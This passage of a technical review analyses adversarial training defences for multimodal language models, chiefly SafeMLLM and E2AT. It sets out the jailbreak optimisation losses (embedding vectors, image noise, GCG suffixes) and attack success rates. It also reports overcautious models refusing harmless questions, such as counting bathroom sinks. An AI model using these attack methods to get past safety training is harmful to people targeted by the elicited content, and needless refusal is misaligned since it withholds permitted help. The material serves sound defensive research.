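In every harmful training example, SafeMLLM simulates an attack on both inputs by adding eight embedding vectors before the request, in place of an image, and eight after it, in place of a text suffix. Yin and colleagues optimise these vectors to make the model comply, then train the model to refuse despite them. They assume that attackers will have the finished weights, so the defence cannot depend on secrecy.

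Optimising a real image and a real suffix together would be more direct, but Yin and colleagues saw two problems with this. It is slow, because the suffix requires a search over the vocabulary and every change to the image has to pass through the vision encoder. The attack can also be too weak, because making compliance more probable may still leave refusal likely enough to occur. The free vectors address the slowness, and an extra loss term addresses the weakness.

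### The attack losses

The front block is $P^h$ and the rear block is $P^t$. Each has $K = 8$ rows, one per vector, and in LLaVA-13B each row holds 5,120 numbers, so a block has 40,960 numbers to optimise. For each harmful request $x_n$, GPT-4 Turbo writes a compliant opening $c_n$ and a refusal $r_n$. It is instructed to vary the wording and to address the particular request in each refusal. The compliant text is only an opening because writing full harmful answers would take a lot of manual work.

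The *target loss* falls as compliance becomes more probable:

$$L_{\text{adv}}^{\text{target}} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(c_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t)$$

The sum covers $N = 4$ requests, which all share the same two blocks. The attack therefore has to find vectors that work on several requests at once, as ImgJP does with its single picture.

The *contrastive loss* compares compliance with refusal:

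$$L_{\text{adv}}^{\text{contra}} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big[\log p_\theta(c_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t) - \log p_\theta(r_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t)\big]$$

This is simpler than it looks. Since $\sigma(\log a - \log b) = a/(a+b)$, each term equals $-\log s_n$, where

$$s_n = \frac{p_\theta(c_n)}{p_\theta(c_n) + p_\theta(r_n)}$$

is compliance's share of the two probabilities combined. The full attack loss is

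$$L_{\text{adv}} = L_{\text{adv}}^{\text{target}} + \lambda L_{\text{adv}}^{\text{contra}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.1$$

Suppose the model initially gives the compliant opening a probability of 0.02 and the refusal 0.18. (Real sentences have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.) The difference of their logarithms is $-2.20$, the share $s$ is 0.10, and the contrastive term is $-\log 0.10 = 2.30$. If the attack raises the probability of compliance to 0.30 and lowers that of refusal to 0.10, the share becomes 0.75 and the term falls to 0.29.

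The gradient shows why Yin and colleagues chose a comparison over a direct penalty on refusal. For one request it is

$$\nabla L_{\text{adv}} = -\big[1 + \lambda(1-s)\big]\nabla \log p_\theta(c) \;+\; \lambda(1-s)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(r)$$

The second part lowers the probability of refusal, with a weight of $\lambda(1-s)$. In the example, this weight falls from 0.09 to 0.025, and it approaches zero as compliance comes to dominate. A direct penalty on $\log p_\theta(r)$ would keep pushing refusal down at full strength because a logarithm has no lower limit, which may be why such a penalty can lead to meaningless text.

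### The defence losses

The model update uses the same two losses with compliance and refusal exchanged:

$$L_{\text{def}} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(r_n \mid P^h, x_n, P^t) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log(1 - s_n)$$

The blocks now stay fixed while the weights change. In the example, the attack left refusal at 0.10 and the share at 0.75, so the defence loss is $2.30 + 0.1 \times 1.39 = 2.44$. If the update raises refusal to 0.45 and lowers compliance to 0.05, the loss falls to 0.81.

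This partly fixes the mismatch between attack and defence that arose when adversarial training moved from labels to sentences. In the contrastive terms, the attack and the defence push the same quantity, $s_n$, in opposite directions, much as in Mądry and colleagues' min-max formula. The target terms still differ, because the attack raises the probability of compliance while the defence raises the probability of refusal.

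A third loss protects ordinary use. It trains the model on $H$ harmless images $I_j$ with questions $q_j$ and good answers $y_j$:

$$L_{\text{utility}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{H} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid I_j, q_j)$$

### One training run

Yin and colleagues start from 100 harmful questions, which GPT-3.5 wrote and people checked, and 500 harmless image-question pairs from LLaVA's own training data. Each iteration then goes as follows:

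1. Draw four harmful questions and obtain a compliant opening and a refusal for each.
2. Fill both blocks with the embeddings of random words. The blocks start afresh every time because the questions have changed.
3. With the weights fixed, take 40 gradient steps on the blocks to reduce $L_{\text{adv}}$, at a learning rate of 0.001.
4. With the blocks fixed, draw four harmless pairs and update the LoRA weights to reduce $L_{\text{def}} + L_{\text{utility}}$.

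The run ends after 250 iterations, having used each harmful question about ten times and each harmless pair about twice. It includes 10,000 attack steps, only twice the 5,000 that VAA uses on a single image, and takes about four hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU.

CAT keeps each shifted embedding within a fixed distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. SafeMLLM has no $\varepsilon$ and no projection step, so only the number and size of its steps (40 small ones) limit how far its vectors can move.

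### Attack success rates

The tests used 7B and 13B versions of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, and the six attacks that Yin and colleagues also ran against R2D2 and CAT. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers and counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave detailed harmful content, not just a promise to help.

Yin and colleagues later published the work at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference. The abstract of that version mentions "multiple" models instead of the preprint's six. PaperNotes, a website that summarises research papers, lists averages for the conference version that differ from the preprint's. The table gives both sets, in percent. The counts in the fourth column are calculated from the preprint's percentages and the number of test requests.

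| Attack | Preprint: undefended | Preprint: SafeMLLM | Successes against SafeMLLM | CVPR: undefended | CVPR: SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | 64.0 | 1.5 | 9 of 600 | 51.3 | 5.2 |
| VAA | 35.8 | 0.4 | 1 of 240 | 32.9 | 1.3 |
| GCG | 59.0 | 0.0 | 0 of 600 | 33.8 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 81.2 | 0.2 | 1 of 600 | 66.7 | 1.3 |
| FigStep | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0 of 300 | 38.0 | 1.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 16.5 | 0.1 | 1 of 972 | 26.6 | 2.3 |

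In the preprint, only 12 of 3,312 attempts succeeded, and six were ImgJP attacks on LLaVA-7B. ImgJP never succeeded against the 13B models. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of trainable weights, although the two sizes of MiniGPT-4 also use different language models.

SafeMLLM's average attack success rate under ImgJP is higher in the conference version. The rates for LLaVA are the same in both versions (6% and 0%), so the increase comes from the other four models, whose average must have risen from 0.75% to a little over 6%. The undefended averages also changed, and GCG's fell from 59% to 34%, which suggests that Yin and colleagues replaced some of the models. If so, the change reflects how SafeMLLM varies between models more than any flaw in the first results. Even the higher figures are well below those for R2D2 and CAT in the same comparison, which are 27.3% and 11.3%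 for ImgJP.

VLGuard, a form of ordinary safety training, fine-tunes a model on harmful images and questions paired with safe answers, without generating any attacks against the model. On the two LLaVA models, it cut the average success rate of FigStep to 1% and of MM-SafetyBench to zero, about as low as SafeMLLM did. But ImgJP still succeeded 62% of the time, GCG 52.5% and AutoDAN 71%. On LLaVA-7B, ImgJP and GCG succeeded more often against the VLGuard-trained model than against the undefended one.

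So refusal training seems to be enough for these two readable-image attacks, but not for optimised attacks. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial step, because VLGuard also uses different training data. Training SafeMLLM on its own 100 questions without the attack steps would be a cleaner test, and the published ablations don't include it.

### What each loss contributes

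Yin and colleagues removed the target loss, then the contrastive loss, from both the attack and the defence, and tested the 13B models with ImgJP:

| Losses used | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 65% | 85% | 59% |
| Target only | 23% | 18% | 0% |
| Contrastive only | 8% | 20% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Either loss alone prevents most of the successes, and using both prevents the rest. LLaVA needs only one of the two losses, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the safety training its language model, Vicuna-1.5, had already received. That training can't be sufficient alone, since ImgJP succeeded 59% of the time on undefended LLaVA-13B, but it may make refusal easier to reinforce. The ablation removes each loss from both steps at once, so it doesn't show whether the contrastive loss helps more by strengthening the attack or the defence.

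The contrastive loss looks better on these numbers, but models trained on it alone often stop writing sensible text. When asked how to contain a riot with violent force, one such model produced a long string of fragments like "iss and andful ands". Another symptom was the word "safe" repeated over and over. The judge counts gibberish as a failed attack, which may account for some of the apparent robustness in the third row.

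The formula for $s_n$ explains the failure. The contrastive loss depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so it can be close to zero even when both are negligible. Suppose a refusal has a probability of $10^{-9}$ and compliance $10^{-12}$. The refusal is a thousand times more probable, so the contrastive defence loss is 0.001. Yet almost all the probability lies on other text, and this loss does not require that text to make sense. The target loss for the same model is 20.7, which pushes the model strongly towards the refusal.

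An attack that uses only the contrastive loss can improve the ratio of compliance to refusal just by making refusal less probable, which doesn't necessarily produce a harmful answer. Yin and colleagues saw this when they plotted the two probabilities during training. Both ended up very low with the contrastive loss alone. The attack was also weaker early on, because it didn't raise the probability of compliance as quickly as an attack using the combined loss.

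The balance between the losses matters little once the contrastive part is large enough. On MiniGPT-4-13B, ImgJP's success rate fell as $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1, then differed by only two percentage points between 0.1 and 10.

When trained without the utility loss, the 13B versions of MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP refused so many harmless questions that their answer quality fell sharply. In one example, the model refused to count the sinks in a bathroom, citing safety and well-being.

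### Why Yin and colleagues do not use real images

The attack runs the language model forwards and backwards 40 times per iteration, so it needs much less computation with the front block, which takes up eight positions, than with an image, which takes up 576 in LLaVA-1.5.

Yin and colleagues measured the saving in their comparison with pixel attacks, which kept the rear block, and with latent adversarial training, a method from Sheshadri and colleagues' *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). If $h_\theta$ stands for the layers up to some point and $g_\theta$ for the rest, the latent attack solves

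$$\delta^* = \arg\max_\delta \log g_\theta\big(c \mid h_\theta(x, q) + \delta\big)$$

Yin and colleagues added such perturbations to the image and text representations at the embedding layer and at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The hours in the table are the iteration times multiplied by 250.

| Model | Attack during training | Seconds per iteration | Hours for 250 iterations | GPU memory | ImgJP success rate |
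|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | Embedding blocks | 20.7 | 1.4 | 30.3 GB | 6% |
| LLaVA-7B | Latent perturbations | 55.7 | 3.9 | 31.9 GB | 10% |
| LLaVA-7B | Image pixels | 84.4 | 5.9 | 32.9 GB | 5% |
| LLaVA-13B | Embedding blocks | 38.7 | 2.7 | 57.5 GB | 0% |
| LLaVA-13B | Latent perturbations | 192.4 | 13.4 | 64.2 GB | 3% |
| LLaVA-13B | Image pixels | 263.6 | 18.3 | 66.1 GB | 0% |

Attacking the embeddings mainly saves time, since it uses only 8% to 13% less memory than the pixel attack. The saving grows with the size of the model. The pixel attack is still practical at this scale, because it takes only 18 hours on one GPU. Speed is a stronger reason to attack the embeddings when the model is larger or the training run is longer.

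LLaVA is a favourable case for this comparison because it represents each image with many vectors. MiniGPT-4-7B uses only 64, and InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4-13B also compress their images, so the embedding blocks would presumably save less time on those models. They should save more time on newer models that pass thousands of image vectors to the language model.

### What the vectors may miss

The vectors are an imperfect substitute for a picture. They can take values that no picture would produce, so some of the training may go towards resisting impossible inputs. A picture can also affect 576 positions, so an attack confined to eight cannot imitate every pattern a picture can produce. An image for LLaVA-1.5 has 338,688 adjustable colour values, about eight times as many numbers as the front block has in LLaVA-13B.

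Using more vectors does not reliably close this gap. Yin and colleagues tried blocks of 2, 8, 32 and 64 vectors on MiniGPT-4-13B. Robustness to ImgJP improved at first but fell at 64, which they attributed to the difficulty of training with so many vectors. A larger set of possible attacks helps only if 40 steps are enough to find strong ones.

The comparison with pixel attacks is the best evidence that the vectors miss little. On LLaVA-7B, the difference between 5% and 6% is one request out of 100. But the comparison covers only one attack on two closely related models, so the vectors may work less well against other attacks or on other models.

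A separate experiment gives more reason for caution. Weng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware DPO*, also trained multimodal models against generated attacks. Their work appeared in the same month as the SafeMLLM preprint, and they too describe it as the first of its kind. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. With a refusal $r$ and a harmful answer $c$, the ordinary DPO loss is

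$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(r \mid x, q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x, q)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(c \mid x, q)}{p_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x, q)}\right)$$

This is SafeMLLM's contrastive defence loss, but with each probability measured relative to a fixed reference model. $\beta$ controls how closely the trained model follows that reference. Weng and colleagues can train the reference model on attacked inputs before DPO, or attack the inputs during DPO.

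They tried each option and the combination on LLaVA-1.5-7B, once with bounded noise on real images and once with perturbations inside the language model. They then attacked the trained models with an image optimised separately for each of 200 harmful requests. The attack succeeded 84.0% of the time on the undefended model and 33.0% after ordinary DPO.

| Where training includes attacks | Noise on real images | Perturbations inside the model |
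|---|---|---|
| Reference model only | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| DPO only | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Both | 0.5% | 2.0% |

Training on real images worked better than training on internal perturbations in all three rows. The difference is small in two rows and very large in the third, where training on internal perturbations barely improved on ordinary DPO. The model trained that way was also more vulnerable to a set of existing multimodal jailbreaks, which succeeded 23.1% of the time, compared with 8.8% after ordinary DPO and 3.4% after training on images. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to patterns specific to its internal representations.

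This result is consistent with Yin and colleagues' own finding that latent perturbations gave slightly weaker protection than pixel perturbations, and it shows that a substitute for real images can work well in one training setup and fail in another. It isn't a direct test of SafeMLLM, which inserts new vectors at the input and doesn't disturb existing ones deeper in the model.

SafeMLLM feeds its free vectors straight into the language model, so the defence loss never reaches the projector, which learns only from harmless pictures. Every harmless training example contains a real image and no harmful one does, so a model could lower its training loss partly by refusing whenever there is no image.

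This shortcut can't explain the low ImgJP and FigStep rates, because those attacks use images. It could have contributed to the results for GCG and AutoDAN, which Yin and colleagues ran without an image to save computation. Their tests of ordinary usefulness use only questions about images, so they wouldn't reveal the shortcut. Testing the model on harmless questions without an image would be an easy way to check for it.

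SafeMLLM optimises its front and rear blocks together, so the model trains against coordinated attacks on both sides of the request. However, none of the six test attacks optimises an image and a suffix together, so the results don't show how well this training protects against a real attack of that kind.

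## Training on noisy images and text suffixes together

E2AT trains a multimodal model on photographs with added noise and harmful requests with a GCG suffix, both attacks that a user could send. Lu and colleagues published the method as ProEAT in March 2025 and renamed it E2AT (for "efficient end-to-end adversarial training") when they revised the paper in January 2026. They reported the results discussed here under the name ProEAT.

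Training has two stages. The first trains only the projector, so that image noise has less effect on what the language model receives. The second trains the projector and language model together to refuse harmful requests while the image and text inputs are both under attack.

### Training the projector

Let $F_p(x)$ be the vectors that the vision encoder and projector together produce from a picture $x$. The attack looks for noise that moves these vectors as far as possible:

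$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_S\Big(\delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_\delta \|F_p(x+\delta^t) - F_p(x)\|_2^2\Big)$$

The projector then learns to make the same distance small:

$$L_{\text{projector}} = \|F_p(x+\delta) - F_p(x)\|_2^2$$

This stage needs no harmful requests or refusals. It takes little compute, since neither step runs the language model. The attack has to start from random noise, because without noise the distance and its gradient are both zero.

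The projector works on vision encoder output that noise has already distorted, so it can only play down the features that noise disturbs most. Suppose the encoder describes a patch with two numbers, $(1.0, 0.2)$, and noise changes them to $(1.0, 0.9)$. A projector that passes both numbers on unchanged has a loss of $0.7^2 = 0.49$. If it learns to halve the second number, the loss falls to $0.35^2 = 0.12$, but this also halves any real difference between pictures that the number carried.

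Taken literally, the formula also gives a perfect loss of zero to a useless projector that produces the same vectors for every picture. Comparing the noisy picture's vectors with the output of a frozen copy of the original projector would rule this out, as would adding a loss on ordinary questions, but the published formula includes neither.

### Attacking the picture and the request

In the second stage, each harmful request $q$ comes with a photograph $x$ and a target $c$ that begins to comply. Lu and colleagues write the image attack's loss as $L(F_p(x+\delta), y^*)$, where $y^*$ is the target text. This can't be quite right, because the projector's output is a set of vectors and assigns no probability to any text. The loss presumably runs through the language model as well, which makes the attack

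$$\delta_x^{t+1} = \Pi_S\Big(\delta_x^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{\delta_x}\big[-\log p_\theta(c \mid x+\delta_x^t,\, q)\big]\Big)$$

The two readings describe different attacks. An attack that stopped at the projector would be much faster, but it could only find noise that changes the image features. An attack that runs through the language model finds noise that makes a harmful answer more probable.

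The text attack minimises GCG's loss, $-\log p_\theta(c \mid q + s)$, over suffixes $s$. The notation is loose again here, because the update in the algorithm's summary subtracts the sign of a gradient from the suffix, which would work on embeddings but not on discrete tokens. Lu and colleagues say elsewhere that they run 20 iterations of GCG, so the update is probably GCG's usual search over replacement tokens.

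The algorithm finishes the image noise before it starts on the suffix, and the suffix's formula doesn't include the image. So although each training example changes both inputs, the two changes aren't optimised to work together. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that these pairs may be weaker than ones an attacker optimises jointly.

With both attacks fixed, the model trains on two losses:

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta_x,\, q+s), \qquad L_{\text{normal}} = -\log p_\theta(y' \mid x', q')$$

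The first term raises the probability of a refusal $r$ under attack, and the second is the usual loss on harmless examples. SafeMLLM also has a term that lowers the probability of compliance relative to refusal, which E2AT lacks.

### Weighting the two losses

Fixed weights could let one objective dominate, so E2AT adjusts them during training. It keeps a moving average of each loss,

$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + (1-\beta) L_t$$

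and gives each objective a weight in proportion to its average:

$$W_{\text{normal}} = \frac{M_{\text{normal}}}{M_{\text{normal}} + M_{\text{adv}}}, \qquad W_{\text{adv}} = \frac{M_{\text{adv}}}{M_{\text{normal}} + M_{\text{adv}}}$$

The weights stay between a minimum and a maximum and always add up to 1. The weighted sum is

$$L_{\text{joint}} = W_{\text{normal}} L_{\text{normal}} + W_{\text{adv}} L_{\text{adv}}$$

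(Another formula in the same paper gives $L_{\text{joint}}$ as the plain sum of the two losses, but the algorithm uses the weighted one.)

Suppose the average normal loss is 1 and the average adversarial loss is 3. The weights are then 0.25 and 0.75, so resisting attacks gets three times as much weight as answering ordinary questions. Now suppose the model learns to refuse and its adversarial loss drops to 0.5, while the normal loss stays at 1. With $\beta = 0.9$, the adversarial average falls to 2.75 after one update and 1.37 after ten. The adversarial weight falls to 0.73 and then 0.58, and eventually settles at 0.33. Because the averages change slowly, a single unusual batch doesn't change the weights much.

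If the averages kept up with the losses exactly, each update would point in the direction that most quickly reduces

$$L_{\text{normal}}^2 + L_{\text{adv}}^2$$

Squaring makes a large loss count for more, so the method favours whichever objective is doing worse.

A task can have a larger loss without being harder, though. Refusals resemble one another, so a model can learn to give them a very high probability. A question about a photograph has many good answers, so even a very good model gives limited probability to the one in the training data. The normal loss therefore can't fall as far, and the weights will tend to shift towards ordinary questions once the model has learned to refuse. This may be desirable, since it protects usefulness late in training, and the minimum weight keeps the adversarial objective from disappearing.

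### A reference term that seems to do little

E2AT adds one more term, which compares the model's losses with those of a reference model:

$$L_{\text{ref}} = \alpha\big[W_{\text{normal}}(L_{\text{normal}} - L_{\text{normal}}^{\text{ref}}) + W_{\text{adv}}(L_{\text{adv}} - L_{\text{adv}}^{\text{ref}})\big]$$

Lu and colleagues intend it to keep the model's behaviour consistent with the reference. The formula doesn't appear to do this. If the reference model is fixed, its losses don't depend on the weights being trained, so they vanish from the gradient. Treating $W_{\text{normal}}$ and $W_{\text{adv}}$ as constants within each update, the gradient of the total loss is

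$$\nabla(L_{\text{joint}} + L_{\text{ref}}) = (1+\alpha)\big(W_{\text{normal}}\nabla L_{\text{normal}} + W_{\text{adv}}\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

This is the gradient without the reference term, multiplied by $1+\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the term would have the same effect as raising the learning rate by 10%, whichever reference model was used.

The reference works differently in DPO because it sits inside a sigmoid, so the size of each update depends on how much more the model already prefers the refusal than the reference does. E2AT's code may contain something similar that is missing from the formula.

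### Results on fixed attacks

Lu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, Bunny-4B and mPLUG-Owl2 (8.2B). They paired 520 harmful requests from AdvBench with ImageNet photographs and limited the noise to 8/255. They report a "step size of 10" for PGD, which probably means ten steps, since a single step of 10/255 would exceed the noise limit. They took the harmless examples from instruction data used to train LLaVA and Bunny.

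The main test was JailBreakV-28K, with a judge based on LLaVA. The benchmark includes three text attacks, which overload the model with a reasoning problem, try to persuade it, or wrap the request in a ready-made jailbreak template, and two attacks that put the request into an image. The table compares E2AT with VLGuard's ordinary safety training and with BlueSuffix, which cleans up the image and text before the model processes them.

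| Model | Defence | Logic | Persuasion | Template | FigStep | Other readable-image attack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.452 |
| LLaVA | VLGuard | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.112 |
| LLaVA | BlueSuffix | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.202 |
| LLaVA | E2AT | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.054 |
| Bunny | None | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.266 |
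| Bunny | BlueSuffix | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.132 |
| Bunny | E2AT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.002 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | None | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.434 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | BlueSuffix | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.226 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | E2AT | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.068 |

E2AT has the lowest mean attack success rate on every model, and the reductions are large. They are evidence of generalisation, because the test attacks use neither optimised noise nor GCG suffixes. The biggest improvement is against jailbreak templates, which had a success rate of at least 0.41 against every other defence Lu and colleagues tried, and between 0.01 and 0.14 against E2AT.

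E2AT's lead over VLGuard on LLaVA comes entirely from templates. The other four attacks have a mean success rate of 0.015 against VLGuard and 0.048 against E2AT. VLGuard also does better against FigStep, which never succeeded against it. *EVA* (2026), a paper on a different defence, found that VLGuard training cut FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from between 0.33 and 0.68 to 0.00 on four other collections of harmful requests. Lu and colleagues tested VLGuard only on LLaVA, using its published weights, because they lacked the details needed to train it on the other models.

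FigStep is E2AT's weak point on mPLUG-Owl2 too, with a success rate of 0.14, compared with 0.04 when the hardened vision encoder was used alone. Without a defense, mPLUG-Owl2 was about as vulnerable to image attacks as LLaVA, and E2AT left both models with a mean success rate of about 0.09 across the two image attacks. Lu and colleagues nevertheless attribute mPLUG-Owl2's resistance to image attacks to its design, in which the vision encoder was trainable during pretraining.

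On MM-SafetyBench, training reduced the mean attack success rate against LLaVA over 13 scenarios from 0.29 to 0.01. VLGuard reached 0.00 and BlueSuffix 0.04. The largest reductions were for malware (from 0.68 to zero) and illegal activity (from 0.65 to zero). The undefended model's rate was already zero in three scenarios, so the average slightly understates the improvement in the other ten.

Lu and colleagues also connected LLaVA to a small robotic arm with a camera and gave it three commands: to put a bomb in a marked zone, a knife on a teddy bear, and a used battery in a cup. The original model carried out all three and the trained model refused. It replied that it could not locate the objects or output their coordinates, and did not mention danger. A model that had lost the ability to produce coordinates might reply the same way. Moving a used battery also isn't obviously harmful. None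 of the three trials described used a clearly harmless command, which would have helped show whether the model recognised danger or failed at the task.

### Which attacks to train on

In one ablation, Lu and colleagues varied the attacks used to train LLaVA. One was FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), a single-step version of PGD. Another, the embedding attack, makes continuous changes to the request's vectors. A third, the static template, presumably replaces the optimised suffix with fixed text.

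| Attacks in training | Logic | Persuasion | Template | FigStep | Other readable-image attack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM and GCG | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| PGD and embedding attack | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| PGD and static template | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| PGD and GCG | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

PGD with GCG has the lowest mean, which supports Lu and colleagues' choice, but all four combinations removed most of the original mean of 0.452. Fixed text, which needs no search, did almost as well as GCG. The logic and persuasion attacks never succeeded against any of these models, so much of the protection against text probably comes from training the model to refuse, regardless of which text attack is used in training.

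The image results vary more and show no clear order. None of the training attacks puts readable words into a picture, so these two columns measure a side effect of training, which can easily differ between runs.

In a second ablation, Lu and colleagues trained Bunny for one epoch with parts of the method removed. The closest available baseline is their preferred run, which used 20 image steps and 10 suffix steps.

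| Bunny | Logic | Persuasion | Template | FigStep | Other readable-image attack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| No projector optimisation | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| No weight updates | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Removing projector optimisation made only the image attacks more successful, which makes sense because text doesn't pass through the projector. The overall difference was small, so most of the protection seems to come from training the language model.

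The moving weights didn't improve average robustness here. With them, the persuasion attack succeeded about half as often, but FigStep succeeded more than four times as often. Ordinary accuracy was about two points higher, so the weights may mainly help usefulness. That would make sense, since they shift training back toward harmless questions once refusing has become easy for the model.

### How much noise to allow

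A larger noise bound gives the attack more freedom, so the model trains on harder examples. Lu and colleagues tried three bounds on LLaVA:

| Noise bound | FigStep | Other readable-image attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8/255 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 16/255 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Both attacks became less successful as the noise bound grew, with most of the change between 4/255 and 8/255. Lu and colleagues chose 8/255 because ordinary accuracy was highest there, about five points above the other two bounds. The lower accuracy at 4/255 is odd because training on weaker noise would normally reduce accuracy less, so part of the difference is probably due to chance.

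It is also odd that noise training helps against FigStep, because FigStep images are clean and legible. Lu and colleagues compare the effect of the 16/255 bound to purifying an image while keeping its meaning. Alternatively, the training may make the model worse at reading. A projector that gives less weight to the features most affected by noise could also give less weight to the fine edges that distinguish letters. FigStep would then fail because the model could not read the request, but the model would also struggle to read a harmless sign. Testing how well the model reads text in harmless images would distinguish the two explanations.

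### Figures that disagree

This possibility bears on a surprising result in the paper. Training the projector alone reduced FigStep's success rate on LLaVA to 0.04, but with the full method it was 0.18, so adding a second stage of defence apparently made the model more vulnerable to this attack.

There are several plausible reasons for this. In the second stage, every harmful request is written in the text, so the model is never trained to refuse a request that appears only in the image. The harmless examples also train it to answer innocent-looking questions about images, and a FigStep prompt looks like one of those. The projector could also lose some of what it learned in the first stage, because the loss no longer includes the distance between noisy and clean features. If projector training had worked partly by making the model worse at reading text in images, training on ordinary images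 could have restored both that ability and the vulnerability.

The difference may also be noise in the experiment. What looks like the same LLaVA model appears in three of the paper's comparisons, each time with an ordinary accuracy of 57.7%, but with different success rates for the two image attacks:

| Where the result appears | FigStep | Other readable-image attack |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 0.18 | 0.00 |
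| Attack combinations (PGD and GCG) | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Noise bounds (8/255) | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The noise-bound comparison covers only image attacks, and its FigStep rate is 0.04, the same as for projector-only training, so it may have used projector-only models. But that wouldn't explain why its accuracy matches the full method's or why the first two rows differ. The rates for the second image attack range from 0.00 to 0.27, and 0.27 is close to the undefended model's 0.32.

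Bunny's figures have a similar problem. For the defended model, Lu and colleagues report a mean attack success rate of 0.002, which matches the results after two or three epochs, and an accuracy of 54.7%, which matches the results after one. After one epoch, the mean success rate was 0.056 and FigStep's was 0.17. In the component ablation, FigStep's success rate is 0.23 against a one-epoch model with the same accuracy.

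These discrepancies are too small to undermine the main finding, since LLaVA's mean is far below 0.452 in both the main comparison (0.054) and the ablation (0.072). But the discrepancies are as large as many of the differences between settings, so the ablations give little reason to prefer one image bound or combination of attacks over another. Several runs per setting would show which differences are real.

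### Real inputs or free vectors

SafeMLLM and E2AT differ mainly in the form of the attack they train against. SafeMLLM (Yin and colleagues) optimises free vectors among the token embeddings, while E2AT (Lu and colleagues) builds a noisy image and a string of tokens.

With real inputs, the model trains only on attacks that someone could send, and the noisy images pass through the projector, which can learn to counter the noise. E2AT's harmful examples also contain images, so the model can't learn to refuse whenever there is no image, a shortcut that SafeMLLM may allow.

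However, E2AT's harmful training examples all contain optimised noise and a suffix, and its harmless examples contain neither, so a model could also learn the shortcut of refusing whenever it detects noise or gibberish. The shortcut can't explain the low rates on JailBreakV-28K, whose attacks contain neither, but it could lead the model to refuse harmless questions about noisy pictures. Training on some harmless examples with noise and random suffixes would remove the shortcut.

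The main drawback of real inputs is the amount of computation the text search requires. With 512 candidates per step, for example, 20 steps of GCG take more than 10,000 forward passes to produce one suffix, compared with SafeMLLM's 40 forward and backward passes for four requests. Lu and colleagues say E2AT needs about as much computation as existing methods, but the suffix search should make it slower than SafeMLLM at producing each new attack.

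The two methods also cover different sets of attacks. E2AT limits image noise to 8 colour levels and creates its image and text attacks separately, so SafeMLLM's attacks are less constrained and better coordinated, but also less realistic. In a separate test with newly optimised images and prompts, E2AT resisted most attacks, so some of its protection extends beyond the attacks used in training.

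No experiment compares SafeMLLM and E2AT directly. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, FigStep succeeded in none of 50 attempts against SafeMLLM and in 18% of attempts against E2AT. Its success rates without the defenses were similar, at 40% and 36% respectively, but the two evaluations used different requests and judges. Training a model with each method on the same requests, then running the same new attacks on both, would show whether E2AT's use of real inputs is worth the extra computation.

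Both methods keep LLaVA's original vision encoder, and there is evidence that this limits what adversarial training can achieve. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, also trained the projector and language model together on attacked images. The model became worse on both clean and attacked images when it used a standard CLIP encoder. Their model had to caption images and answer questions about them correctly despite the noise, which requires accurate visual features. E2AT's model only has to refuse a request that it can still read in the text, so it can succeed even when the noise has corrupted its visual features.

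## Hardening the vision encoder: seeing correctly and refusing correctly

A multimodal model can be robust in two different senses. It may describe a picture correctly even after someone has added noise to it, or it may refuse a harmful request whatever the picture contains. For an attacked picture $x+\delta$, the two goals are to keep these probabilities high:

$$\text{seeing: } p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta,\, q) \qquad\qquad \text{refusing: } p_\theta(r \mid x+\delta,\, q_{\text{harmful}})$$

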